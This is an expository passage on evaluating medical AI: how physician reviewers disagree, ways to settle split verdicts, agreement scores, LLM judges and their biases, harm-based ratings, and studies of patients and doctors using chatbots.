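Even specialists checking the same text for errors may find different ones. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, compared two reports on each of 600 chest x-rays, one by a radiologist and one by MAIRA-X, an AI model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Three of the study's nine radiologists checked each report without knowing its source. They could change, delete or add sentences, but not for style, and they rated each error as critical or clinically insignificant.

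The radiologists made corrections at 369 points in the AI reports. At 295 of these (80%), only one of the report's three reviewers made a correction. The same was true of 258 of the 302 points corrected in the original reports (85%). Real agreement was even lower, because Sharma and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing if they rewrote the same sentence in different ways or added different missing findings to the same report.

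Some of these disagreements were about facts. One AI report located the tip of a catheter in the large vein above the heart. One radiologist changed the location to a neighbouring vein, another wrote that the catheter looped into a vein in the neck, and the third left the sentence unchanged. At most one of them can have been right. Other disagreements were about what a report should mention. On another x-ray, one radiologist added a healed arm fracture, another added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third changed nothing.

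Reviewers also disagreed about how severe errors were. When an AI report said that a catheter tip was in the wrong place and recommended repositioning it, one reviewer changed the name of the vein and rated the error critical, although the recommendation stayed the same. Residents gave the worst score to more reports than senior radiologists did.

It is tempting to conclude from the 80% that most corrections came from fussy reviewers. But the figure fits the opposite explanation equally well. Suppose that every correction was justified and that each radiologist independently noticed one error in five. Among the errors that at least one of the three noticed, the share with a single finder would be

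3 × 0.2 × 0.8² / (1 − 0.8³) = 79%.

In that case a majority vote would throw out most of the genuine corrections and catch only about 10% of all the errors in the reports.

Sharma and colleagues checked the critical errors more carefully. The three most senior radiologists reviewed every case in which anyone had found one, and the majority decided. The share of AI reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1%, and the share of original reports fell from 3.0% to 1.2%. The gap stayed just under two percentage points, but AI reports went from being about 1.6 times as likely as original reports to contain a critical error to about 2.6 times as likely. Nobody rechecked the reports in which no reviewer had found a critical error, so any errors that all three reviewers had missed remained uncounted.

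### Five ways to settle one case

Suppose the 88-year-old takes warfarin, and a system recommends an antibiotic tablet that strengthens warfarin's effect, without mentioning extra blood tests. Of five physicians who review the answer, three call it safe. A fourth says it needs changes because it doesn't explain how well she must be before she comes off the drip. The fifth has noticed the warfarin and calls the answer unsafe.

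A majority vote labels the answer "safe" by three votes to two. Voting works badly for omissions like this one because most reviewers may overlook them for the same reason. The final label also looks the same as a unanimous one unless the evaluator publishes the count.

Bringing in a third reader only when the first two disagree saves time, because most cases need only two. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of skin biopsies, used this method. The final diagnosis was the one that two of the three pathologists gave, or the middle one if all three differed. Under this rule, seven of the ten possible groups of three from the five physicians above would reach "safe", three would reach "needs changes", and none would reach "unsafe", so the verdict would depend on who was on duty. In the three groups that reach "needs changes", the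 result omits the warfarin and keeps only the reason about the drip.

Second opinions reduce errors on average but don't eliminate them. Cutler and Kolter, commenting on a simulation with breast biopsies, report that the share of cases misclassified by the panel's standard fell from 24.7% to 18% when every case received a second opinion.

In a discussion, the fifth physician can tell the others about the warfarin, and all five may then agree that the answer is unsafe. The great advantage of discussion over counting votes is that one physician with a good reason can correct four who are mistaken. But the fifth physician may be a junior doctor who stays quiet, or a confident colleague may persuade everyone that the interaction is minor. The final verdict would look unanimous in any of these cases, so an evaluator should record each physician's verdict before the discussion and ask anyone who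 changes it to write down why.

Discussion can also fail to produce agreement. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathology experts from the UK and Ireland read ten biopsies that local groups had discussed without reaching agreement. The experts then discussed the biopsies in two online meetings. All ten women had the area removed after the biopsy, with no cancer found, and their next mammograms were normal. Such follow-up is a useful check on a consensus because it doesn't depend on how persuasive anyone was.

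The Delphi method is meant to keep the exchange of reasons but remove the social pressure. Each physician gives a verdict and a reason in private. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, and they all judge the case again, usually for two or three rounds. If the summary mentions the warfarin, the second round might produce four votes for "unsafe" and one for "needs changes". If it gives only the totals, the fifth physician learns that most colleagues think the answer is safe, and may give in. Because the summary can strongly influence the verdicts, the evaluator should publish it with the results.

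The last option is to leave the case unsettled and keep all five verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this for benchmarks, because it lets a reader distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. But "20% unsafe" could mean that one physician in five dislikes early switches to tablets, or that only one in five read the list of medicines, so a benchmark should report the physicians' reasons along with their verdicts. A hospital would still have to decide whether to use the system.

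| Method | Likely verdict | What the verdict hides |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | The reason for the dissent |
| Third reader | Safe or needs changes | The effect of who the readers were |
| Discussion | Unsafe, if the fifth physician speaks up | Whether evidence or seniority decided it |
| Delphi rounds | Unsafe, if the summary includes the reason | The organiser's choice of what to pass on |
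| Full spread | 3 safe, 1 needs changes, 1 unsafe | Whether the split is over facts or preferences |

The best choice depends on the cause, so reviewers should give a one-line reason whenever they judge an answer unsafe or in need of changes. If the reason is a fact, such as the warfarin, someone can check the record and correct the other verdicts. If the physicians made different assumptions about missing information, the evaluator should repair the case and have them judge it again. If they read a criterion differently, it needs rewording. The splits that remain after these fixes are mostly differences of clinical judgment or plain inconsistency, and reporting them honestly means keeping the full spread of verdicts.

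Reviewers can also distinguish differences from errors as they work. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), reviewers compared an AI's treatment plans for breast cancer with those of a hospital team. When the AI proposed something the team had not, the reviewers had to say whether it was a real treatment and whether it could still be appropriate for that patient. The study's precision score counts every such proposal as an error, even if the reviewers judged it appropriate, so readers need to see the reviewers' judgments as well as the score.

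### Comparing a system with several experts

An evaluator who keeps several opinions needs a way to score a system against all of them. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the system's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Seven resident physicians and several language models read 360 patient-doctor conversations and gave three possible diagnoses for each.

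For any two of these participants, recall is the share of conversations in which at least one diagnosis on the first list matches one on the second. The relative score, which the paper calls RRAD, is in its strict form

average recall between the system and each expert / average recall between pairs of experts.

A score above 1 means the system agrees with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. RPAD, the corresponding score for precision, uses the share of matching pairs among all possible pairings between two lists.

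There is also a lenient form, which divides the system's best result with any expert by the worst result between any two experts. A "hardness" setting H, from 0 to 1, blends the two forms:

RRAD = ((1 − H) × best system–expert + H × average system–expert) / ((1 − H) × worst expert–expert + H × average expert–expert).

The choice between the strict and lenient scores can change whether a system passes. Suppose that three experts match one another in 50%, 60% and 70% of conversations, and that a poor system matches them in 20%, 20% and 55%. Its strict score, which divides the system's average by the experts' average, is 31.7 / 60 = 0.53, a clear failure. Its lenient score, which divides the system's highest rate by the experts' lowest, is 55 / 50 = 1.10, a pass. Adding experts can only make the lenient test easier, since each new one may raise the system's highest rate or lower the experts'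 lowest. Evaluators should use the strict score.

On the strict form with three diagnoses, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.92. Kopanichuk and colleagues consider the differences among the leading models too small to matter. They prefer these scores to kappa, which normally uses only the first diagnosis and counts two closely related diagnoses as a complete disagreement.

They also write that DeepSeek-V3 "reliably outperforms experts" on relative recall, which could mislead readers into thinking that it diagnoses more accurately. A system can score above 1 just by giving the most popular diagnosis. Suppose each expert gives that diagnosis 70% of the time and otherwise gives one that nobody else does. Two experts will agree in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of conversations. A system that always gives the popular diagnosis will agree with each expert in 70% of conversations, so it will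 score 0.70 / 0.49 = 1.43, even if the popular diagnosis is wrong every time.

The score also depends on software that determines whether two differently worded diagnoses match. The software was 98% accurate, but that figure is easy to reach because most pairs of diagnoses plainly don't match. About 9% of the matches it reported were wrong. The paper lists pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition, as one example of a match.

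In half of the conversations, an expert played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. For those conversations, Kopanichuk and colleagues could also have counted how often each model and physician named the right disease. This would have shown whether the models that agreed most with the physicians were also the most accurate.

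## Using language models as reviewers

LLM judges can mark answers alone or as a jury, whose verdicts the evaluator combines. Their main attraction is speed. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a judge using PDSQI-9, the nine-item scale for summaries of patient records, took 22 seconds per summary and cost about five cents, while physicians took about ten minutes. But a fast score is useful only if it means roughly what a physician's score would, so evaluators have to compare LLM and physician scores on the same answers.

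### Setting up a judge

The evaluator writes a prompt containing the case, the answer to be scored and the scoring rules, which is roughly what a physician reviewer would receive. The prompt also specifies a format for the reply so that a program can read it.

For a rating scale, the judge returns a score on each dimension. Croxford and colleagues gave their judges the patient's notes, the summary and the full PDSQI-9 rules. Their best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also received five examples. Examples made GPT-4o worse in the same study, according to *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of LLM judges in healthcare. In *CliCARE* (2025), which covers AI summaries and advice for cancer patients, the judge scored four dimensions from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the answers because judges can favour one position in a list.

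A judge model can mark a response against a rubric one criterion at a time, as GPT-4.1 does on HealthBench. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) similarly used a jury of ten models to decide whether each key fact was present in a clinical summary.

Feng and colleagues gave three models the same questions and pairs of answers that their physicians had compared side by side. They hid the systems' names and randomised the answers' positions. Each model received the same five options and five dimensions as the physicians, with instructions to act as an expert US physician and to use "tie" only for answers it truly could not tell apart. The paper doesn't mention giving the physicians that instruction about ties, which matters for the results below.

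### One physician, a majority or a ranking

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested how well models answer questions about patients' records. GPT-4o mini judged each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a clinician's reference answer. Two physicians then marked 100 of the same answers. One required complete agreement with the reference, while the other accepted answers that got the main point right.

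The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician but 0.572 with the lenient one, about the same as the 0.559 between the two physicians. A study that recruited only one of them would have found the judge either nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on which physician it chose. The difference also affects the main results, since the judge accepted 14 of these 100 answers, the strict physician 13 and the lenient physician 26.

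Comparing the judge with the majority opinion of several physicians makes the result depend less on one physician's habits. Basu later had three physicians mark 79 answers, and the judge's kappa with their majority was 0.911. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the jury's kappa with the majority opinion of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though the intervals overlapped.

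A judge's errors on single answers, like a physician's, can cancel out when the evaluator ranks systems by their average scores, unless the judge favours one system. Basu had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, re-mark all 301 of GPT-4o's answers. The two judges disagreed on 33 answers, but based on their published accuracy figures, one accepted 79 and the other 78.

### Why the judge's kappa was higher than the physicians'

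In Basu's study, the three physicians agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.566, while the judge agreed with their majority at 0.911. A simple model produces almost the same figures, even though the gap seems paradoxical.

Suppose that 25 of 100 answers are correct by a standard that everyone is trying to apply. (A quarter is realistic because Basu balanced the sample across the judge's four labels, only one of which was "correct".) Each physician slips on a random 10% of answers, and the judge never slips. Two physicians then agree on

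0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. The majority is wrong only when at least two physicians slip on the same answer, which happens on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of answers. The judge therefore matches the majority 97.2% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.93.

Part of the gap arises because the judge is compared with the physicians' majority, while the physicians are compared with one another. In the model, a fourth physician who also got 10% of answers wrong would have a kappa of about 0.70 with the majority, but 0.57 with another physician. The German study of exam answers by Philipp and colleagues found the same effect in real data. The average kappa was 0.61 between pairs of physicians and 0.71 when each physician was compared with the majority of the other nine. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69.

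Basu's judge was probably more consistent than a single physician, which is an advantage. But the "correct" answers in the model are only those physicians tend to accept, so the higher kappa doesn't show better medical judgment than theirs. The judge also had a reference answer, so the 0.911 is weak evidence of how well it would do without one.

### Summaries, notes and patients' questions

Croxford and colleagues tested their judges on 40 summaries that seven physicians had already scored with PDSQI-9. They ran o3-mini seven times on each summary and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians. The ICC was 0.818, with an interval from 0.772 to 0.854. The ICC was 0.710 on a different task, listing a patient's current problems.

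This is the best evidence for judges that use a rating scale, but it applies to the median of seven runs. A single 22-second run may be less reliable, and seven cost only about 35 cents, so evaluators have little reason to rely on one. The judge was not perfectly calibrated. The median difference between its scores and the physicians' was zero, but at least a quarter of the scores differed by a point or more in the same direction. Several authors work for Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records.

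Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a jury of three models score the free-text answers in *MedHELM*, a suite of 35 medical tests. To validate the jury, they had clinicians score 56 of the answers. The jury's agreement with the clinicians (ICC 0.47) was slightly higher than the clinicians' average agreement with each other (0.43). Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians.

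| Answers | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 notes from doctor–patient conversations | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

That conclusion is too strong, because the interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which is too wide to show whether the jury agreed with clinicians more or less than they agreed with one another. BERTScore also beat the clinicians' 0.43, but it shouldn't replace a physician, since it can give a high score to a report that reverses a finding. On the visit notes, the jury did worse than simple word overlap.

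Bedi and colleagues also standardised each reviewer's scores before calculating the ICC. This removes differences in strictness, so the ICC couldn't show whether a jury was too generous to every answer. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026) reports that kind of generosity. Experts gave 101 health messages a median total of 16 out of 25, while Claude and Gemini gave 18 and ChatGPT gave 19. The experts used the lowest score for 12% of their ratings, but Claude and Gemini never used it. All three models scored fairly consistently when the researchers repeated the prompts, so checking a judge's consistency would not have exposed the problem.

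### MedVAL

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, a way to train judge models without physicians' labels. One model writes two versions of a medical text, one sound and one with errors of a chosen severity. A checking model rates how badly each version departs from the source. The researchers then train the judge on the examples where the ratings match the intended severity.

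To test the judges, 12 physicians graded 840 AI-written texts from "no risk" to "high risk". After training, the average F1 score for separating safe texts from unsafe ones rose from 66% to 83% across five models. Most of that gain came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 15% to 81%. The average for the other four rose only from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o's score fell by about a point. It raised fewer false alarms but caught 79% of the unsafe texts, down from 84%, which many hospitals would consider a bad trade.

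The comparison with physicians is fairer than in many such studies because Aali and colleagues held GPT-4o and a randomly chosen physician to the same standard. Several physicians had graded 90 of the texts, and both were compared with the majority grade. GPT-4o's F1 score was not lower than the physician's by more than the allowed margin of 0.05.

The test set contained far more unsafe texts than a hospital would normally see, because the researchers had asked models to insert errors. The published figures imply that about 55% were unsafe. If only 50 of 1,000 texts were unsafe in practice, the untrained GPT-4o would catch about 42 of them but also flag about 132 of the 950 safe ones, so about three in four of its warnings would be false.

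The judges did worst at condensing a patient's message into a single question, one of the tasks on which physicians also struggled to agree. Aali and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between physicians' agreement and GPT-4o's performance, but with only six tasks, that could easily be chance. On Spanish translations, physicians agreed most (alpha of 0.94), yet GPT-4o's F1 for the four risk levels was only 48%.

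### Self-preference and abstention

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Philipp and colleagues had five models answer questions and mark the answers. They compared each model's marks for its own answers with the marks that models from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five gave their own answers higher marks, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, gave its own answers marks about four points lower. Models also favoured answers from another model in the same family in five of six comparisons.

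Differences of this size, 8 to 16 points, could close the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, which answered 66% and 57% of the questions correctly by the physicians' verdicts. But the method can't separate self-preference from general leniency. A model that marked everyone's answers ten points too high would also appear to favour itself by ten points. To separate the two, the researchers would have to subtract the model's leniency towards unrelated systems. The HealthBench mental-health study, which did correct for strictness, found no self-preference.

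Side-by-side comparisons largely avoid the leniency problem, because a judge can't favour both answers at once. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 still favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness for care, although the physicians ranked those answers last on every dimension. A preference for long answers can't explain this, since GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Croxford and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4o judged its own summaries more harshly than another model judged them.

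Judges also differ from physicians in how often they abstain. In the German study, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two judges closest to the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. A model may cover more fields than any one physician, so some of this difference may be justified. But when such a judge is wrong, the evaluator can't tell from its output that a physician should review the answer.

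### Rankings and juries in the OpenEvidence study

Feng and colleagues report that the judges generally agreed with physicians on the best of the four systems but ordered the rest differently. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Four systems make six pairs, so the five dimensions give 30 pairs. The last column below converts the published averages into pairs.

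| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| Jury of all three | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |

Guessing would get 15 of the 30 pairs right on average. A judge that put the physicians' favourite first on all five dimensions would get at least 15 right. GPT-5.5 and the jury got fewer, so neither can have done so every time. If Gemini always put the favourite first, it got only seven of the other 15 pairs right, which is no better than guessing. Some of the disagreements with the physicians mean little, because the physicians could barely distinguish Gemini from Claude on accuracy. With only four systems, the tau values are very imprecise.

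The judges' win differences were more extreme than the physicians', which Feng and colleagues call overconfidence. The instruction to avoid ties may explain at least part of this. If a judge turns near-ties into narrow wins, and those wins mostly go to the same system, that system's margin grows even though the judge doesn't favor it any more strongly than the physicians do.

The jury did worse than two of its three members. Pooling removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but it keeps errors the judges share, and one judge with a strong bias can tip close results. Pooling may have worked in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where the jury agreed with physicians much more than any single model did, because the task was narrower. The models checked whether a summary mentioned a certain fact, and ten models are likely to make mistakes on different summaries. Choosing the better of two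 treatment plans depends on medical knowledge and taste, which models may well share.

Other results suggest that a jury may not help much. In the German study, the best combination of five judges raised kappa by only 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose and tested the combination on the same answers. When Croxford and colleagues had several judges discuss each summary, the ICC fell from 0.818 to 0.768. In one case, both judges gave a summary 5 for organisation, and the model running the discussion accepted the score because they agreed. The physicians' median score was 3, the same score o3-mini gave alone.

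### Errors that judges inherit

Validating a judge against physicians can make it worse at catching errors they miss. Suppose three physicians label a sample of discharge plans and none notices that an antibiotic interacts with warfarin. A judge that flags the interaction appears to have raised a false alarm. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt to improve agreement, the judge may stop flagging the interaction.

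A language model judge can miss errors made by a related system, even if it has no preference for its own style. If a model lacks information about a drug interaction, it will leave the interaction out of its treatment plan and fail to flag the omission when it marks that plan. Some apparent self-preference may arise this way, because a judge will rate an answer as accurate when it matches what the judge learned in training. A judge from another company is less likely to have the same gap, but it was probably trained on many of the same texts, so judges from different companies can still make the same mistake.

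The evaluator can test for both problems by planting known errors, including some that physicians often overlook. It also helps to have a specialist review the cases where the judge and the physicians disagree, without knowing who gave which verdict. Otherwise every disagreement counts against the judge, even when it was right.

### How a judge distorts a hallucination rate

In Basu's study of 79 answers, the judge and the physicians agreed on the type of error for 73% of hallucinations. This doesn't mean that the judge missed 27% of them. Basu had selected the answers using the judge's own labels, and an invented fact can be hard to distinguish from faulty reasoning. But suppose that a judge did miss 27%. The rate it measured would be

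measured rate = true rate × 0.73 + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

| True rate | Measured, no false alarms | Measured, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 25.4% |

A judge that misses some hallucinations but raises no false alarms always makes a system look safer than it is. If the judge also flags 5% of clean texts, it makes a system with few hallucinations look worse than it is and one with many look better. At a true rate of 10%, the measured rate is 11.8%, which is close only because the missed hallucinations and false alarms partly cancel out. Among 1,000 summaries, the judge would still miss 27 of the 100 hallucinations, and 45 of its 118 warnings would be wrong.

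The judge also shrinks differences between systems. If one system hallucinates in 10% of summaries and another in 5%, the measured rates are 11.8% and 8.4%, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2. The ranking can even reverse if the judge tends to miss the kinds of errors that one system makes. Suppose it catches only half of the hallucinations by a related system with a true rate of 10%, but 73% of those by an unrelated system with a true rate of 8%. With the same 5% of false alarms, the measured rates are 9.5% and 10.4%, so the related system appears better even though it hallucinates more often.

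An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate).

For the measured 11.8%, this gives (0.118 − 0.05) / (0.73 − 0.05) = 10%. However, the share caught is an estimate. If physicians found only 20 hallucinations in the validation sample, the true share caught could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%, and the corrected rate would range from 15% down to 8%. The evaluator should also estimate the judge's error rates separately for each system, because an average would hide the bias in the last example.

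### A procedure for using a judge

Before relying on a judge, the evaluator should have at least three physicians label a sample of answers from every system, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Estimating the share of hallucinations that the judge catches to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 75 real hallucinations. If hallucinations are rare, the evaluator can add answers that probably contain them, then weight the results to match their normal frequency. The evaluator should set aside half of the sample until the judge's prompt is final, because a judge will look better on the answers used to tune it.

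The evaluator should report the judge's agreement with physicians separately for answers on which the physicians split. Suppose the physicians are unanimous on 160 of 200 answers and split on 40. If the judge matches the majority on 152 of the unanimous answers and 24 of the split ones, its overall agreement is 88%, but its agreement is 95% on the unanimous answers and only 60% on the split ones. Low agreement on split answers doesn't always reflect a flaw in the judge, since a different panel might have reached a different majority, but it does mean physicians should review such answers. When physicians haven't labelled new answers, disagreement between two judges may help identify the ones physicians would split on, and the labelled sample can show how well that works.

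The main judge should come from a different model family than the systems under test. When the test includes systems from every major family, the evaluator can use several judges, leave each one out when its own family's answers are involved, and publish each judge's results as well as the combined result.

The evaluator should request a fixed version of the judge and save the exact prompt. The German researchers requested their best judge under the name "gemini-flash-latest", which Google can redirect to a newer model. If the judge or the prompt changes, the evaluator can rerun the judge on the answers physicians have already labelled. If the system under test changes, physicians need to label a new sample, because the new version may make errors that the old sample doesn't contain.

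## Measuring harm, use and patient outcomes

Physicians and LLM judges score what a system writes, but the patient's health depends on what someone does with it. To measure something closer to patients' health, evaluators can estimate the harm that would follow if a doctor acted on the advice, check whether a system completes a clinical task, watch people use it, or follow the health of real patients. All four methods still depend on physicians' opinions at some point.

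### Rating actions instead of answers

A safety rating scale gives one score to a whole answer. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), specialists instead rated each action that an answer might recommend. The 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist a question about a patient in writing and gets written advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients and added facts where a case had too few to answer the question.

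To list the possible actions, they asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case. They condensed the 17,278 suggestions to 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. A panel of 29 physicians then rated the actions from 1 to 9. Three panel members, including at least two specialists, independently rated each action, which produced 12,747 ratings.

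| Rating | Should the doctor do it? | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Yes | Leaving it out | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Unclear | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | No | Recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An LLM judge identifies which of the listed actions a system's answer recommends.

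In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the judge found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the dose more slowly after preventive drugs, which the paper presents as the weaker answer. Both answers are clear and well organised, so a reviewer scoring them on style would see little difference.

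Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who did nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so its 37% rate of severe errors is the share of cases with at least one action that all three physicians considered critical. If four-fifths of the weakest system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a critical action in about half of those cases (0.8 × 24.6 / 37 = 53%).

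### What the harm ratings take from physicians

The ratings are opinions about what would happen, since nobody carried out the actions. Wu and colleagues report that the three physicians' ratings were "concordant", meaning within two points of each other, for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant, even though one physician thinks that leaving the action out would do mild harm and another thinks the harm would be severe. The 95.5% therefore measures agreement on what to do, not on how dangerous a mistake would be. Requiring unanimity for "severe" is a sensible precaution, but it discards dangers that only one of the three physicians recognised.

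The judge agreed with physicians about which actions an answer contained (weighted kappa of 0.80, versus 0.78 between physicians). This validates the matching of actions to answers but not the harm ratings. The judge was strict, often marking an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder.

The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights to keep the ranking of systems stable. No evidence from patients shows that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Readers with different priorities can look at the severe-error rate separately.

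Wu and colleagues warn that their rates are not rates of real events. The gap between the two is easier to see as a product:

chance of harm = chance of the error × chance that nobody corrects it × chance that it then hurts the patient.

Suppose a system makes a severe omission in 10% of cases, doctors notice 70% of these, and one in five of the rest injures the patient. The chance of harm per case is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.6%. NOHARM estimates how often severe omissions occur and how bad the injury could be. The share that doctors miss depends on the people using the system, and the share of missed omissions that injure patients can be established only by following patients.

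### Checking the record after the work

Evaluators have something more definite to check when a system can enter orders than when it only gives advice. In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 tasks from real consultations and loaded each patient's altered record into a test version of a hospital record system. The model receives instructions like those a doctor might give a colleague, then has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note. Each task takes 27 steps on average.

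The tasks have 670 checkpoints. For orders, a program checks the record afterwards to see whether the order exists and has the right drug, dose and frequency. For risk scores, the program calculates the correct value from the record, and a language model finds the agent's value in its note. LLM judges mark clinical reasoning and documentation against a rubric.

Checking the record catches a failure that a physician reviewing only the text would miss. Liu and colleagues examined the failed orders of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the most common cause was the model writing the correct action in its note but never placing the order. A physician who read "start a statin" in the note would probably approve it, even though the patient would go home without the drug.

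A model completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. In May, GPT-5.5 had the best score, completing 46% of tasks on an average attempt but only 28% in all three attempts. *InclusionMed* tested newer models in the autumn, and Claude Fable 5.1 (62%), Claude Opus 5.5 (61%) and Gemini 4 Argon (59%) were effectively tied. Each model attempted each of the 100 tasks only once, so the scores have a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

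The all-or-nothing rule makes the models look weaker than a count of checkpoints would. Claude Fable 5.1 failed only 62 of the 670 checkpoints, or about 9%, but those failures caused it to fail 38 of the 100 tasks. The rule is reasonable if the model failed a checkpoint by ordering the wrong dose, but harsh if it left a minor detail out of a note. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a wrong conclusion and more often left out one element that the rubric required, such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

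PhysicianBench depends on physicians more than its program checks suggest. Only 112 of the checkpoints test whether the model carried out an action, while 455 test reasoning or documentation. The program checks also rely on someone's judgment of the right order. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks and approved changes to them, and a model that orders a defensible alternative will fail if the panel did not allow for it. The simulated patient also never reacts to treatment. An order can match the checkpoint and still be a poor choice for the real patient whose record was used.

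### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models that can give good medical advice help people make better decisions. They randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Each participant had to identify what might be wrong in a medical scenario and choose what to do about it. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

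| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group. Scores for identifying conditions were at least 60 points lower when a person used the model than when the model was given the scenario directly. Scores for choosing a course of action fell by only about 12 points, partly because the models were not very good at this even on their own.

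Bean and colleagues attribute the failures to the interaction between user and model. A person may not mention the symptom that matters, and may then overlook the right suggestion among several in the reply. A physician who reviews only the model's answer to a complete, well-written question will see neither problem. Simulated patients are not a safe substitute for real participants, since Bean and colleagues found that tests with them did not predict real participants' failures.

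The models are several generations old, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants were working through scenarios, whereas real patients may describe their symptoms more fully or be too worried to read carefully. The size of the gap may therefore not apply to today's chatbots. The study shows that a model's high score when tested alone is not evidence that its users will do well. The study still needed experts to judge which conditions and course of action were right in each scenario.

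### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors can also fail to use a model's good advice. Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for six NOHARM cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose. The plans were better on average in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who chatted with GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. With all of GPT-5.4's recommendations added, their plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's.

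Some of those omissions may have been deliberate and others oversights, but the scores don't show which, as with the physicians' answers on HealthBench Professional.

The commentary *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* tabulates earlier studies of this kind, two by Goh and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and one by McDuff and colleagues (2025). The last column below is the share of the gap between physicians and AI that the physicians closed with the AI's help.

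| Study | Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh, 2025 | Treatment and other decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Right diagnosis in a list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

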